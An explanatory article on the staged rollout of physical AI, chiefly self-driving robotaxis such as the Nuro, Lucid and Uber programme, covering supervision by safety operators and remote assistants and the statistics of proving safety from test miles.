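# Staged rollout of physical AI under human supervision

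## What physical AI is and how a staged rollout works

Physical AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a car, a truck or a robot. The term is recent, and in *Physical AI*, a book-length survey, the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026) found no consensus on its definition. The team proposed defining physical AI as systems that sense their physical surroundings, model them and act on them in a continuous feedback loop, within the limits of the real world. Feedback is the important part of this definition. When a self-driving car brakes, its sensors register the new distance to the car ahead and the software adjusts the brakes again, many times a second and usually with nobody approving each step.

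Developers cannot test such a machine in every situation it will encounter around people, so many use a staged rollout, releasing it in steps. Each step reduces supervision or widens use, and is supposed to depend on evidence from the step before. Developers of self-driving cars have taken this approach furthest, and most of the examples below come from them.

### Why a physical error differs from a chatbot's

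When a chatbot gives a wrong answer, the reader normally has time to doubt it, look it up or ask a colleague before anyone comes to harm. A car travelling at 45 mph covers about 20 metres every second, so if its software misreads a pedestrian 20 metres ahead, there is only about one second to intervene. Reviewing the error afterwards can help the next car avoid it, but an injury can't be reversed the way a company can retract a bad paragraph or restore a deleted file.

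A moving machine also has no equivalent of a chatbot declining to answer, which usually has little consequence. For a car in traffic, braking hard, holding its lane and swerving all carry risks, and even a car that stops safely may block an ambulance. A robot halfway through lifting a patient out of bed has the same problem.

The difference in risk between physical AI and software is one of degree. Software agents that move money or delete records can do irreversible damage, and bad medical advice from a chatbot can injure someone who follows it. But a light, slow-moving robot arm may bump into someone without hurting them. The danger depends on how fast and forcefully the machine moves, who is within reach, and how long a human has to step in. A developer can control all of these to some extent, and a staged rollout consists largely of controlling them.

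### The usual sequence

Development usually starts in simulation, where software drives through a virtual world and collisions do no physical harm. Next, a real vehicle drives on a closed course with hazards that the testers arrange. Nuro, which develops self-driving software, used a circuit in Las Vegas for this. Infobae's *Uber empezó a probar robotaxis sin nadie al volante* (2026) describes cars driving there with nobody aboard and facing situations such as pedestrians crossing and other road users failing to give way.

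The developer next moves to public roads with a safety operator, a trained person in or beside the machine who watches it and can take control at once. After that, the developer removes the operator and carries its own employees as passengers. It then opens a limited service to the public, and later expands to more places, longer hours and more vehicles.

In a staged rollout, employees ride before the public does. They know they are taking part in a test and can report a fault in terms an engineer can use, though their behavior probably varies less than that of paying strangers. GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026) gives an example. Once the operator is gone, a car that halts unexpectedly has to come to a predictable stop, and something in the cabin has to explain the halt to a passenger who has no one to ask. Employee rides can expose a failure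 of that kind before a member of the public encounters it.

Pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers have not agreed to take part, but they share the road with the machine from the day it leaves the closed course. Early public stages limit how many of these people are exposed and for how long, but they do not confine the risk to volunteers.

In practice, the stages overlap. Simulation continues after road testing begins, and one city may be at a later stage than another. A rollout can also go backwards. UA.News' *Uber announced the launch of driverless robotaxis in 2027*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had to take its cars off all US highways after California regulators issued an order on safety grounds.

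### What "no driver" means

Driverless operation means that no safety operator is in the vehicle. People elsewhere usually still have a part in the trip, and they may help in two quite different ways.

In remote assistance, a distant person answers queries the machine sends or suggests a path, while the machine keeps control. For example, a car might stop at a row of traffic cones and send a request. The assistant looks at the camera images and marks a path around the cones, and the car's software steers and brakes. In teleoperation, the distant person controls the machine's movements directly, using a video feed. This depends on the connection, and if the signal is lost, the car has to operate without the operator's input. Delay also matters. If images and commands together take half a second to travel, a car at 45 mph moves about 10 metres before the operator's correction reaches it.

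Safety operators and remote assistants protect against different errors. A safety operator can respond to a mistake the software has not registered, such as failing to detect a cyclist. Remote assistance generally starts with a request from the software, which is not sent if the software has not registered a problem. A company that moves its staff from the driver's seat to a control room can therefore still help a stuck car, but it loses most of its protection against unregistered mistakes. The move may also save money, since one assistant can serve several cars in turn, while a safety operator can watch only one.

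Public descriptions often leave this difference unclear. According to UA.News, Uber will handle "remote supervision and monitoring" of the robotaxi trips discussed below. That wording leaves open whether the staff will only advise the cars or can also drive them.

### The settings behind the stages

A developer can change several settings, including who supervises the system and from where. Another setting is the operational design domain, meaning the places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is meant to operate. Level 4, the industry's grade for cars that need no human driver within stated limits, includes this idea. Miles (2026), in *Uber Robotaxis Are Now Driving Without Humans*, cites the US road-safety regulator's account of Level 4 and adds that the limits may concern geography, road type or weather.

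A permit can set such a boundary in specific terms. Electrek (2026) reported that the permit Nuro received in May 2026 allowed driverless testing in two California counties, Santa Clara and San Mateo, at up to 45 mph, by day or night. Operators also shrink the domain temporarily when conditions worsen. In November 2026, Waymo suspended its San Francisco service ahead of forecast storms and possible flooding, after talks with the city, according to Inc. Russia.

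Speed is part of the operational design domain, but it also affects how bad a collision will be. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so a car at 45 mph has more than three times the energy of the same car at 25 mph. Lower speed also gives everyone more time to react. For a robot arm or a supervised household robot, the corresponding setting is often the maximum force its motors may apply.

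Adding cars to a fleet leaves the risk per mile unchanged, at least at first, but multiplies the miles driven. Suppose a dangerous fault appears once every two years in a fleet of 100 cars. In a fleet of 35,000 cars, with each car driving as much on similar roads, it would appear about every two days. Because it drives fewer miles, a small fleet limits the damage from an undiscovered fault, but it may also take a very long time to reveal one. The cars also share software, so a defect in it affects all of them. A single Waymo software recall that November covered more than 4,400 vehicles, according to Inc. Russia.

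The last setting is the software version, and the hardware should be listed with it. An update may fix one fault and introduce another, so the old version's record is only partial evidence about the new one.

Changing two settings together makes the results harder to read, and a little arithmetic shows why. Imagine that operators take control 10 times per 10,000 miles in one city. The developer installs new software, moves the cars to a second city and again counts 10 takeovers per 10,000 miles. If the two effects multiply, then

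change in takeover rate = effect of software × effect of city = 1.

The new software may have halved the rate while a harder city doubled it (½ × 2), or neither may have had any effect (1 × 1). The software may also have raised the rate by 25% while an easier city lowered it by 20% (1.25 × 0.8). The count is consistent with all three explanations. Running the new software in the first city before moving would separate the effects, but it would delay the move by some weeks or months.

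Removing the safety operator makes this problem worse, because the developer can no longer count takeovers from the driver's seat. It must instead count events such as crashes, stalled cars and requests for remote help, none of which is directly comparable with the earlier takeover figure. If the software changes on the same day, the developer has no common measure to isolate the effect of that change.

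A developer need not freeze its software to keep its data consistent. Withholding a repair for a known fault would be hard to defend, and no company could test every combination of software version, city, speed and supervisor. A reasonable compromise is to retest the software after each substantial change, first in simulation and on the closed course, then for a period on the road with operators aboard, before it runs driverless.

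### A current example: Nuro, Lucid and Uber

A robotaxi programme in the San Francisco Bay Area went through most of these stages in about 16 months. Nuro supplies the driving software, Lucid builds the electric cars, and Uber will offer the rides. The three companies announced the programme on 17 July 2025, when a prototype was already driving itself on the Las Vegas circuit. Uber aimed to deploy at least 20,000 vehicles over six years, with the first launch in 2026 (Lucid, 2025). RTTNews reported that Nuro would use simulation, closed-course tests and supervised road tests to build a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

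Nuro received the first test cars in September 2025. Drivers were still operating them manually on public roads in late October, a Nuro spokesperson told Insurance Journal (2025). Supervised self-driving on public roads began in December, starting in the Bay Area, Lucid (2026) announced the following month. In April 2026, Uber's employees began hailing the cars through the company's app, with a safety operator still at the wheel. The Next Web's *Uber and Nuro begin employee testing of a Lucid Gravity robotaxi* describes the purpose as seeing how the software, vehicle and passenger experience worked together, especially at pickup and drop-off, which are among the hardest parts technically.

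California's Department of Motor Vehicles granted the driverless testing permit in May 2026. On 24 November, the companies announced that testing with no operator aboard had begun in Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale. Engadget's *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis* and GeekRadar report, citing the announcement, that employees will take the first driverless rides and that the public launch should follow in the first quarter of 2027. The German investor page *Lucid Aktie* still gave that schedule in early December. Houston is planned as the second market, later in 2027, and the cars there still carry safety operators.

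The November step was cautious in some respects. All four cities are in Santa Clara County, so the cars began in only part of the area the permit allowed. The fleet is also small compared with the 35,000 cars Uber has since committed to buy. Inc. Russia estimates several dozen cars at first, perhaps rising to several hundred after the launch.

The fleet for this phase also has newer hardware and software than the cars that drove with operators, according to Infobae, which cites The Verge. Part of the supervised record therefore comes from a somewhat different machine. The hardware matters because the driving software only requests a rate of deceleration, GeekRadar explains, and Lucid's vehicle divides the braking between the electric motors and the hydraulic brakes. The upgrades may be minor, and the closed-course runs may have tested them well. Neither Engadget nor GeekRadar reports how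 many miles the upgraded cars drove under supervision before the operators left, which would be the most useful figure.

The vehicles will change again for public service. An Uber spokesperson told Insurance Journal in 2025 that those cars would be separate from the test fleet, and in late November 2026 Lucid was still weeks away from building the first of them.

The timetable also raises doubt about whether evidence decides when each stage begins, because the partners named a launch year before any of these cars had driven itself on a public road under supervision. The launch then slipped from late 2026 into 2027. According to Infobae, Nuro's chief operating officer, Andrew Chapin, said the company needed to refine the product and complete its final permits, and he called the delay insubstantial. The delay is equally consistent with a company waiting for evidence and with an ordinary late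 project.

### The two claims

The case for staged rollout is that supervision limits harm while the system is unproven, and that each stage produces evidence that justifies the next. Supervision limits harm only if the supervisor notices the error, has time to act and chooses the right correction, possibly after hours in which the machine needed no help. To justify the next stage, the record from one stage must be long enough to reveal dangerous faults, some of them very rare, and conditions in the two stages must be similar enough for that record to remain relevant.

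Supervision also makes it harder to judge how safe the car would be on its own. When a safety operator brakes for a pedestrian, the pedestrian is safe, but nobody finds out whether the car would have braked by itself half a second later. A year without a crash may reflect a very good car or a mediocre one with alert operators. To tell these apart before removing the operator, a developer has to estimate what the car would have done without the operator's interventions.

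## Why no amount of testing covers the real world

Even if a developer could estimate perfectly what the car would have done alone on every supervised mile, the developer would still need a very large number of miles, because the worst accidents are rare. In the United States, about one person dies on the roads for every 90 million miles of driving. If a test fleet covers 10 million miles without a death, that is weak evidence that the car is safe, since ordinary human drivers would cover the same distance without a death about nine times in ten.

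### The distance needed to establish a death rate

The best-known calculation of the distance required comes from Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, which RAND, a US research organisation, published in 2016. It assumes a car has the same probability F of a failure in every mile. A failure can be a death, an injury or a crash, depending on what the tester measures. The probability of one mile without a failure is R = 1 − F, and if the miles are independent, the probability of n miles without a failure is Rⁿ.

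Now suppose the car does drive n miles without a failure. The tester wants to rule out the possibility that the car is no better than some benchmark and has merely been lucky. A car exactly at the benchmark would produce such a clean record with probability Rⁿ, so the tester chooses a confidence level C and keeps driving until this probability has fallen to 1 − C:

Rⁿ = 1 − C, and therefore n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

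For their benchmark, Kalra and Paddock took the US death rate in 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. That makes F = 0.0000000109 and R = 0.9999999891. At 95% confidence,

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999999891) ≈ 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover this distance. Because the 2.996 in the formula is nearly 3, a rule of thumb is that a tester needs to cover about three times the average distance between failures without a failure.

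The latest full-year figures change the answer little. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, gives a fatality rate of 1.10, which lowers the requirement to about 272 million miles. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026. That would raise the requirement to 294 million miles, although the rate is usually lower in the first half of a year than over the whole year.

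Location matters more. NHTSA estimates that the 2025 rate ranged from 0.47 in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico, so the required failure-free distance would be 637 million miles in Rhode Island and 188 million in New Mexico. A national average is therefore a poor human benchmark (the crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads) for a service that runs in a few cities.

The website Driverless Future rightly argues that RAND should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, because one crash can kill several people for reasons that have little to do with the driver. The site lists 35,091 deaths in 32,166 fatal crashes, so this change would raise the requirement by only about 9%, to roughly 300 million miles.

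The 275 million miles is a minimum that applies only if nobody dies. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million. Even cars safer than human drivers would often fail to reach 275 million miles without a death. The chance of success is about 22% for a car twice as safe and about 74% for one ten times as safe.

Estimating the death rate itself takes far longer than showing that it lies below a limit. Random variation in a count of x deaths is roughly √x, so the 95% margin of error, as a fraction of the count, is about 1.96/√x. To bring that down to 20%, the tester needs

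x = (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths,

and at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, 96 deaths take about 8.8 billion miles. The hundred cars would need 400 years. Comparing two similar rates is harder still. If a car really is 20% safer than human drivers, Kalra and Paddock calculate that a test needs 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing it at 95% confidence.

Developers could instead measure injuries and crashes, which are more common than deaths. By RAND's figures, 3.9 million miles with no reported injuries would be enough to show that the cars match the human injury rate, and 1.6 million miles with no reported crashes would be enough for the crash rate. A developer can cover those distances in months. But they assume a perfect record, and Google's cars had 11 crashes in their first 1.3 million miles, four serious enough to require a report to California's Department of Motor Vehicles.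 Estimating the rates to within 20% would take 125 million miles for injuries and 51 million for crashes.

The human figures are also uncertain, because people do not report every minor crash. A good injury record does not guarantee a good fatality record, because software might avoid nearly all the low-speed collisions that are common in the human statistics and still have a rare fault at 45 mph.

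### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers worked through this problem long before robotaxis existed. In *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, Strigini calls the RAND result "not news" and points to *Validation of ultra-high dependability for software-based systems*, which he and Bev Littlewood published in 1993. They considered software such as aircraft flight controls, for which the usual target is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. By the rule of three, demonstrating this at 95% confidence takes three billion hours without a failure. That would take one computer more than 340,000 years, or 10,000 computers running at once about 34 years. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that nobody could establish the safety of such software by running it and waiting, not that the software must be unsafe.

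In the same year Ricky Butler and George Finelli, of NASA, reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also examined an apparent solution, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the versions check each other. If two versions each fail once in 10,000 hours and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. Testers can check each version's failure rate in a few years or less. But the teams may make the same mistake on the same difficult input. Showing that they don't, to the precision required, takes about as long as testing the combined system directly.

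Self-driving cars have the same difficulty with their sensors. A car with cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) is surely safer than one with cameras alone, but how much safer depends on how often all three fail together, for instance in heavy spray from a lorry. Strigini notes that developers don't know which conditions make each subsystem fail or how far those conditions overlap.

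The target for cars is less strict than the one for aircraft. At an average of 25 mph, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about one death in 3.7 million hours, which is about 270 times as frequent as the aircraft target of one failure in a billion hours. A large commercial fleet can therefore drive enough to test whether it meets the target, but a prototype fleet can't.

### When most hazards are rare

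In the calculation so far, every failure counts the same and the car never changes. But developers fix the faults they find, so a car might become acceptably safe as it drives, fails and is fixed, without anyone proving its death rate in advance. Whether this works depends on how the remaining danger is spread among different hazards.

Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, illustrated the problem in *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018). In the version here, which uses the same logic but distances 100 times shorter, one car mishandles 100 types of hazard, each of which turns up once per million miles. Another mishandles 100,000 types, each of which turns up once per billion miles. Both cars meet a hazard they can't handle once every 10,000 miles. Each then drives 10 million test miles, and its developer perfectly repairs every fault that appears.

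| | Short list | Long list |
|---|---|---|
| Types of hazard | 100 | 100,000 |
| Frequency of each type | one per million miles | one per billion miles |
| Frequency of all types together | one per 10,000 miles | one per 10,000 miles |
| Events during the test | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Types seen at least once | practically all | about 1% |
| Frequency after the repairs | almost zero | one per 10,100 miles |

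Before the repairs, the cars have the same failure rate, and their developers have the same number of events to work through. The repairs leave one car nearly free of these hazards and improve the other by about 1%. Halving the failure rate takes about 700,000 miles of driving and repairing for the car with the short list of hazards, and about 700 million miles for the car with the long list.

The long list is an example of a heavy tail, a distribution in which very many different rare events together make up much of the risk. Koopman's 2018 slides put a question mark after the claim that real roads have one, but he has since become more confident. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he argues that companies have spent tens of billions of dollars and learned that there are too many unusual cases to catch, and he takes their reliance on remote assistants as an admission of this. However,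 he doesn't count the types of hazard, and the use of remote assistants is weak evidence because a company might want someone available to help a stalled car even if the list of hazards were short.

It is also reasonable to argue that better software shortens the list of hazards. A car that has learned to recognise particular objects needs separate training for a mattress, a ladder and a fallen kayak in the road, but one that slows for anything solid it can't identify may handle all three, reducing three hazards to one or none. Olson, an industry figure quoted by Tech Brew (2026), similarly says that a system built on memorising examples needs hundreds of millions of miles of data, while one that can reason about how people and the world behave needs much less.

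This may well be true of the driving a car needs to learn from, but it does not reduce the driving needed to demonstrate a death rate, because the RAND formula uses only the number of miles and the number of failures. Slowing down as a fallback works only if the software detects that something is unfamiliar. Koopman recommended this ability in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), but he wrote in his later essay that the problem is far from solved, since machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in just these situations.

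### Estimating what remains unseen

A developer can't count the hazards it has never met, but it can estimate how often it will meet new ones. The standard method is the Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised during wartime codebreaking and his colleague I. J. Good published in 1953. Ecologists later used it to estimate how much of an animal population belongs to species they had not yet found. The formula is

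share of future events that will be of an unseen type ≈ N₁ / N,

where N is the number of events in the log and N₁ is the number of types that appear in it exactly once.

This works because each event in the log can be treated as if it were the next one. An event would have surprised someone who had seen all the others if its type appears only once in the log. Such events make up a fraction N₁/N of the log, so the next event on the road should be a surprise about equally often.

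On the long list above, about 990 of the 1,000 events would be the only examples of their type. The estimate would therefore be 99%, which is correct. From it, the developer would know that its repairs had achieved almost nothing. On the short list, nearly every type would appear several times, so the estimate would be close to zero. A real log would probably fall somewhere between. If 200 types appeared only once among 1,000 events in 10 million miles, about 20% of future events would be of new types, or about one such event every 50,000 miles.

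The estimate depends heavily on how engineers define a type. If they file every obstruction under "object in road", few types will appear only once and the estimate will be reassuringly low, but it will rise if they count ladders and kayaks separately. Events also have to be reasonably independent. Two hundred cars that stall in the same power cut add 200 events to N but represent only one situation. Errors that neither the software nor the safety operator notices never enter the log. Finally, the estimate covers the frequency of unseen events but not their severity.

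In *Coverage Driven Metrics (Metrics Episode 5)* (2020), Koopman proposed tracking a simpler measure, how often new surprises arrive. He warned that a million miles without one means only that further driving has become an expensive way to find them. The rule of three supports this warning, because a million miles without a new surprise is still consistent with up to three per million miles. At that rate, a fleet that drives two billion miles a year could meet as many as 6,000.

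### Combinations, reactions and changes

Many rare situations involve ordinary things in unusual arrangements. Koopman's example is a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Training data would include plenty of people, poles and stop signs, but the correct behavior depends on the relationship between them.

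Thirty conditions that can each be present or absent, such as rain, low sun, a cyclist or a worn lane marking, give more than a billion combinations. Testing them all at a minute each would take about 2,000 years, and every added condition doubles the time. Most of these combinations pose no special difficulty, though, and a single repair can cover many of those that do. *What's Hard About Long Tails?* concludes from this growth that fixing problems one at a time will never bring failures close to zero because each problem is different, which is too strong as a general rule. Testers can also cover every pair of conditions, since there are only 1,740 ways to set any two of the 30. But some dangerous cases may arise only when four or five conditions occur together, and testing every pair can't rule that out.

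People also change how they behave around the machine. The accident rate from a situation is the frequency of that situation multiplied by the chance that the car mishandles it. Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of a robotaxi once every 1,000 miles, and the car fails to stop in time once in 100,000 such cases. That is one collision per 100 million miles. If pedestrians learn that robotaxis always brake and begin to step out ten times as often, there will be one collision per 10 million miles with the same software.

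People might equally become more careful around the cars. Either way, a small pilot would probably miss the change, because most people would meet the cars too rarely to form new habits. Strigini describes traffic as an evolving system in which many participants are learning. He lists the growing share of automated cars among the trends his statistical models leave out.

The machine also changes. Koopman (2025) pointed out in a mailing-list discussion of the RAND paper (*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*) that every software update, perhaps weekly, could invalidate earlier experience. RAND's hundred cars would cover 420,000 miles in a week, about 0.15% of the 275 million they need.

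However, restarting testing from zero after each update would be excessive. *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles* argues that no single version will drive hundreds of millions of miles until fleets are massive, but that tests of the old version still matter because each version closely resembles the one before. Strigini likewise thinks it would be crazy to treat an improved car as having no experience, but adds that someone has to work out how much the old experience proves. That depends on the update. New wording on the passenger screen should leave the evidence intact, while a retrained perception model might invalidate much of it.

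*Coverage Driven Metrics* describes a self-driving test car's first encounter with kangaroos in Australia. The car's software estimated an animal's distance by assuming its feet were on the ground, so it misjudged the distance to a kangaroo in mid-hop. A billion simulated miles would not have exposed the fault unless someone had thought to put kangaroos in the simulator.

Failures also cluster by place and date. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*, mention blizzards, clock changes and Halloween costumes, which can present many cars with the same unfamiliar situation on the same day. Since the cars share software, they may all respond badly. This violates the RAND formula's assumption that miles are independent, so a million miles driven by a large fleet in one mild summer are weaker evidence of safety than a million spread over several years.

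### Where testing remains useful

Testing is still useful, because it can show that a car is dangerous much sooner than it can show that one is safe. A car ten times as deadly as human drivers would have a 95% chance of causing at least one death within 27.5 million miles, a tenth of the distance in the RAND calculation. With safety operators aboard, the developer can find out even sooner by looking for near misses and takeovers instead of deaths. An immature system also has many common faults, and the short list is the right model for those.

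Testers can improve on ordinary driving by concentrating on difficult moments. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes a car following another vehicle. Most combinations of distance and speed are safe, so nearly all random tests cover safe cases. Suppose a car meets sudden hard braking once every 10,000 miles of normal driving, and testers stage 3,000 such events without a collision. By the rule of three, they can be 95% confident that the car collides in fewer than one in 1,000 such events, or less than once per 10 million miles of normal driving. It would take 30 million miles of normal driving to encounter 3,000 of these events.

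The saving holds only if the staged braking resembles what happens on the road and the figure of once per 10,000 miles is right. The calculation also leaves out any hazard that nobody has listed.

Kalra and Paddock recommended simulation, scenario tests and other methods alongside road driving, and suggested that pilot studies might be an essential step before widespread use. That is close to the argument for staged rollout. But deployment takes as many miles as testing to show that a system is safe, and the early stages are small. *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) gives 70,000 miles a year as the average for a New York taxi. At that rate, a robotaxi service with 50 cars would drive 3.5 million miles in a year. If no one died in that time, the company could rule out, at 95% confidence, only a death rate worse than about one per 1.2 million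 miles, which is nearly 80 times the human rate.

A large fleet can cover the required miles much faster. In the mailing-list discussion, another contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* asked why RAND had assumed only 100 cars, and calculated that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The 35,000 cars that Uber has committed to buy could cover 275 million miles in about six weeks at the New York rate. But by then all 35,000 would be on the road among people who had not agreed to the experiment. A company has to decide whether to build up to a fleet of that size based on the much smaller driving record it has beforehand and what it knew about the car before testing it on public roads. Bayesian statistics offers a way to combine the two.

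## How confidence can grow from one stage to the next

A Bayesian calculation starts from a prior, which is the probability someone gives a claim before seeing new evidence, and updates it as the evidence arrives. For a self-driving car, the claim might be that it kills fewer people per mile than human drivers do. The prior would come from the car's design, simulation and closed-course tests, and the new evidence from driving on public roads.

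A full calculation needs a prior, which gives a probability for every possible death rate, and nobody can justify that much detail about a new car. Analysts often use a mathematically convenient curve, but when the road record contains no deaths, the answer can depend heavily on the choice of curve. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this problem by having the assessor state only a few beliefs that they can defend, then use whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the most pessimistic conclusion.

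Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to the RAND problem. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident, before any road testing, that a car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. The most pessimistic use of the other 10% is to put it all on a car only just worse than the human rate, because driving takes longest to expose such a car. If p is the human death rate per mile and ε is a hundredth of it, then after n miles without a death the odds that the car is the good one are

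(0.9 / 0.1) × e^((p − ε)n).

Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so n = ln(19/9) / (p − ε), or about 69 million miles. The strong prior therefore reduces the driving by three-quarters from the 275 million miles that RAND's method requires, but the 50-car taxi service in the last section would still take about 20 years to complete it. If the assessor's prior confidence is only 10%, the same calculation gives 476 million miles.

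### Asking only about the next stage

A company deciding whether to go from 20 cars to 100 needs to know the chance of getting through the next stage without a mishap, but doesn't yet need to know the lifetime death rate. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) shows how to calculate that chance. A mishap can be a death, any crash or a breach of some safety limit, provided the past record counts the same thing.

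The calculation needs one belief, the prior probability Pp that the system has no dangerous design fault. If it has none, its driving software will never cause a mishap. Mishaps caused by a burst tyre or another driver's recklessness don't count. With probability 1 − Pp, the system has such a fault, which causes a mishap on each trip with unknown probability q.

Suppose the system has completed T trips without a mishap, and the company is interested in the next kT trips. A faultless system was certain to produce this clean record. A faulty one had a chance of h = (1 − q)ᵀ of doing so, which is the chance that the fault stays hidden for T trips. Bayes' theorem then gives

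P(no mishap in the next kT trips) = [Pp + (1 − Pp)hᵏ⁺¹] / [Pp + (1 − Pp)h].

The denominator is the chance of the clean record so far, and the numerator is the chance of a clean record that also covers the next kT trips.

Nobody knows q, so the assessor looks for the value that gives the lowest answer. A fault that causes frequent mishaps would almost certainly have shown up already, and a very rare one would probably stay hidden through the next stage too, so the worst value lies in between. The assessor only needs to check single values of q, because any mixture of them gives a weighted average of their separate answers, which can't be lower than the lowest one.

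Take Pp = 0.9 and a future five times as long as the past. The answer is lowest when h is about 0.69:

(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.69⁶) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.69) ≈ 0.911 / 0.969 ≈ 0.94.

The chance of no mishap is therefore at least 94% for any value of q. In this worst case, the fault would cause a mishap about once in 2.7T trips, so it could easily have caused none in T trips but would probably cause at least one in the next 5T.

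Bishop and colleagues define the confidence horizon as the amount of future operation for which an assessor can claim a chosen probability of no mishap. They express it as a multiple, k, of past operation. This table gives the Pp that an assessor needs for different horizons, using an earlier worst-case result from Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*.

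| Horizon as a multiple of past operation | Pp for 90% confidence | Pp for 95% | Pp for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

An assessor who sees a 50% chance that the system has a dangerous fault can still be 95% confident that it will operate safely for another fifth of the distance it has already covered safely. After 10 million safe miles, that is another 2 million. If those are also safe, the next stage can be 2.4 million miles.

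When the horizon is 100 times as long as the past driving, the assessor needs a prior almost as high as the confidence they end up with, so the driving adds almost nothing. The same is largely true of the 94% example. Before the system has driven, a Pp of 0.9 already implies at least a 90% chance that it will never cause a mishap, and the clean record added four percentage points to that.

### From miles to months

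A company also needs to know how long the horizon will last. If the fleet stays the same size, a year without incidents gives a horizon of k years. A growing fleet uses up its horizon faster.

Suppose a factory adds cars at a constant rate and every car drives the same distance each month. The fleet grows in proportion to time, so its total distance grows in proportion to time squared. The horizon ends when the total distance is k + 1 times what it is now, which happens at √(k + 1) times the period that has already passed. So

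horizon in calendar time = (√(k + 1) − 1) × time since production began.

For k = 5 the multiplier is 1.45, so a clean year supports about another 17 months instead of five years. The production rate doesn't matter as long as it stays constant. If the company opens an identical second production line after five years, the horizon falls from 7.2 years to 5.8, although the larger fleet then builds its record faster.

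The horizon may shrink most, proportionally, at the end of a pilot, when a very small fleet starts to grow. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, a company runs five vehicles for 24 months. Its Pp is 0.92, which gives k = 5 at 95% confidence. The pilot's 120 vehicle-months of clean operation therefore give a horizon of 600 vehicle-months, which would last those five vehicles ten years. If the factory then adds 10 vehicles a month, the horizon falls to 10 months. If it adds only 3 a month for the first year and 10 a month after that, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months. The company then has about 50% more time to discover a problem before its claim runs out, but it has 41 vehicles at the end of that year instead of 125.

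### Mine trucks and consumer cars

These results depend on several assumptions. The vehicle and the way people use it must stay the same, since q describes one system in one set of conditions. Mishaps on different trips must be independent, or nearly so. There must have been no mishap so far, because a single one proves that the system has a fault and reduces Pp to zero. The company must also get a value for Pp from other evidence, because basing it on the same clean record would count that record twice.

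A driverless truck in an open-pit mine could meet all of these conditions. It does the same few jobs in a closed area, and its operator has good reason to leave working software alone. A simple monitor that brakes for any obstacle may be enough to keep it safe, and engineers can check such a monitor thoroughly enough to give a high Pp. With k = 5 and a fixed fleet, a clean first year supports the next five, and five clean years would support the remaining 25 of a planned 30-year life.

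Consumer cars meet hardly any of these conditions. Developers update the software often, and traffic is too complicated for a simple monitor. The company cannot credibly give a probability that the system has no dangerous fault, so it has to start from a weaker belief, such as 80% confidence that the car has no more than one accident per 100 million km. The formula still works as an approximation while the fleet has driven so little that accidents at even this rate would add almost nothing to the risk. If the company accepts 90% confidence, k is about 3. One test car driving 10,000 km a month could become three after one clean month and nine after two. After three clean months the fleet has covered 13 vehicle-months, which gives nine cars a horizon of 39 vehicle-months, or 4.3 calendar months.

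The approximation is good for about the first 100 vehicle-months, or a million km. After that, the developer needs new evidence from outside the driving record. If the developer initially believed only that the car fails less than once in 1,000 trips, the worst-case calculation will never give a better rate than that, even after a billion trips without a failure.

A large fleet of consumer cars will also have mishaps eventually, even if the cars are acceptably safe. If the target is one mishap per 100 million km, a fleet that exactly meets it has a 10% chance of at least one mishap in the first 10 million km and a 50% chance by 70 million. A mishap in the first 100,000 km would be a strong sign that something was wrong, but one after 10 million km could result from bad luck or from cars ten times worse than the target. Bishop and colleagues say their method can't yet distinguish these cases,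 and recommend it for consumer cars only in the early period. A robotaxi with a fixed service area falls between the truck and the consumer car, probably closer to the car because it drives in public traffic and its software changes.

### Carrying evidence into new conditions

A rollout deliberately changes conditions, so the developer needs to know how far the old record still applies. Zhao and colleagues considered a company that has driven 69 million miles in City A without a death, which is enough for 95% confidence there under their strong prior. The company then moves to City B. It needs no further driving if it is certain that B is no more dangerous than A, about 19 million miles in B without a death if it is 99% sure, and about 170 million if it is 80% sure.

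This last figure is more than twice what the company needed in City A, where it started with no road record. It is higher because the company had direct grounds for 90% confidence in the car's safety in A, but for B it has only a comparison with A that may be wrong. A longer clean record in A can even weaken the case that the car is safe in B, because it could also mean that A was unusually easy and B is the exception.

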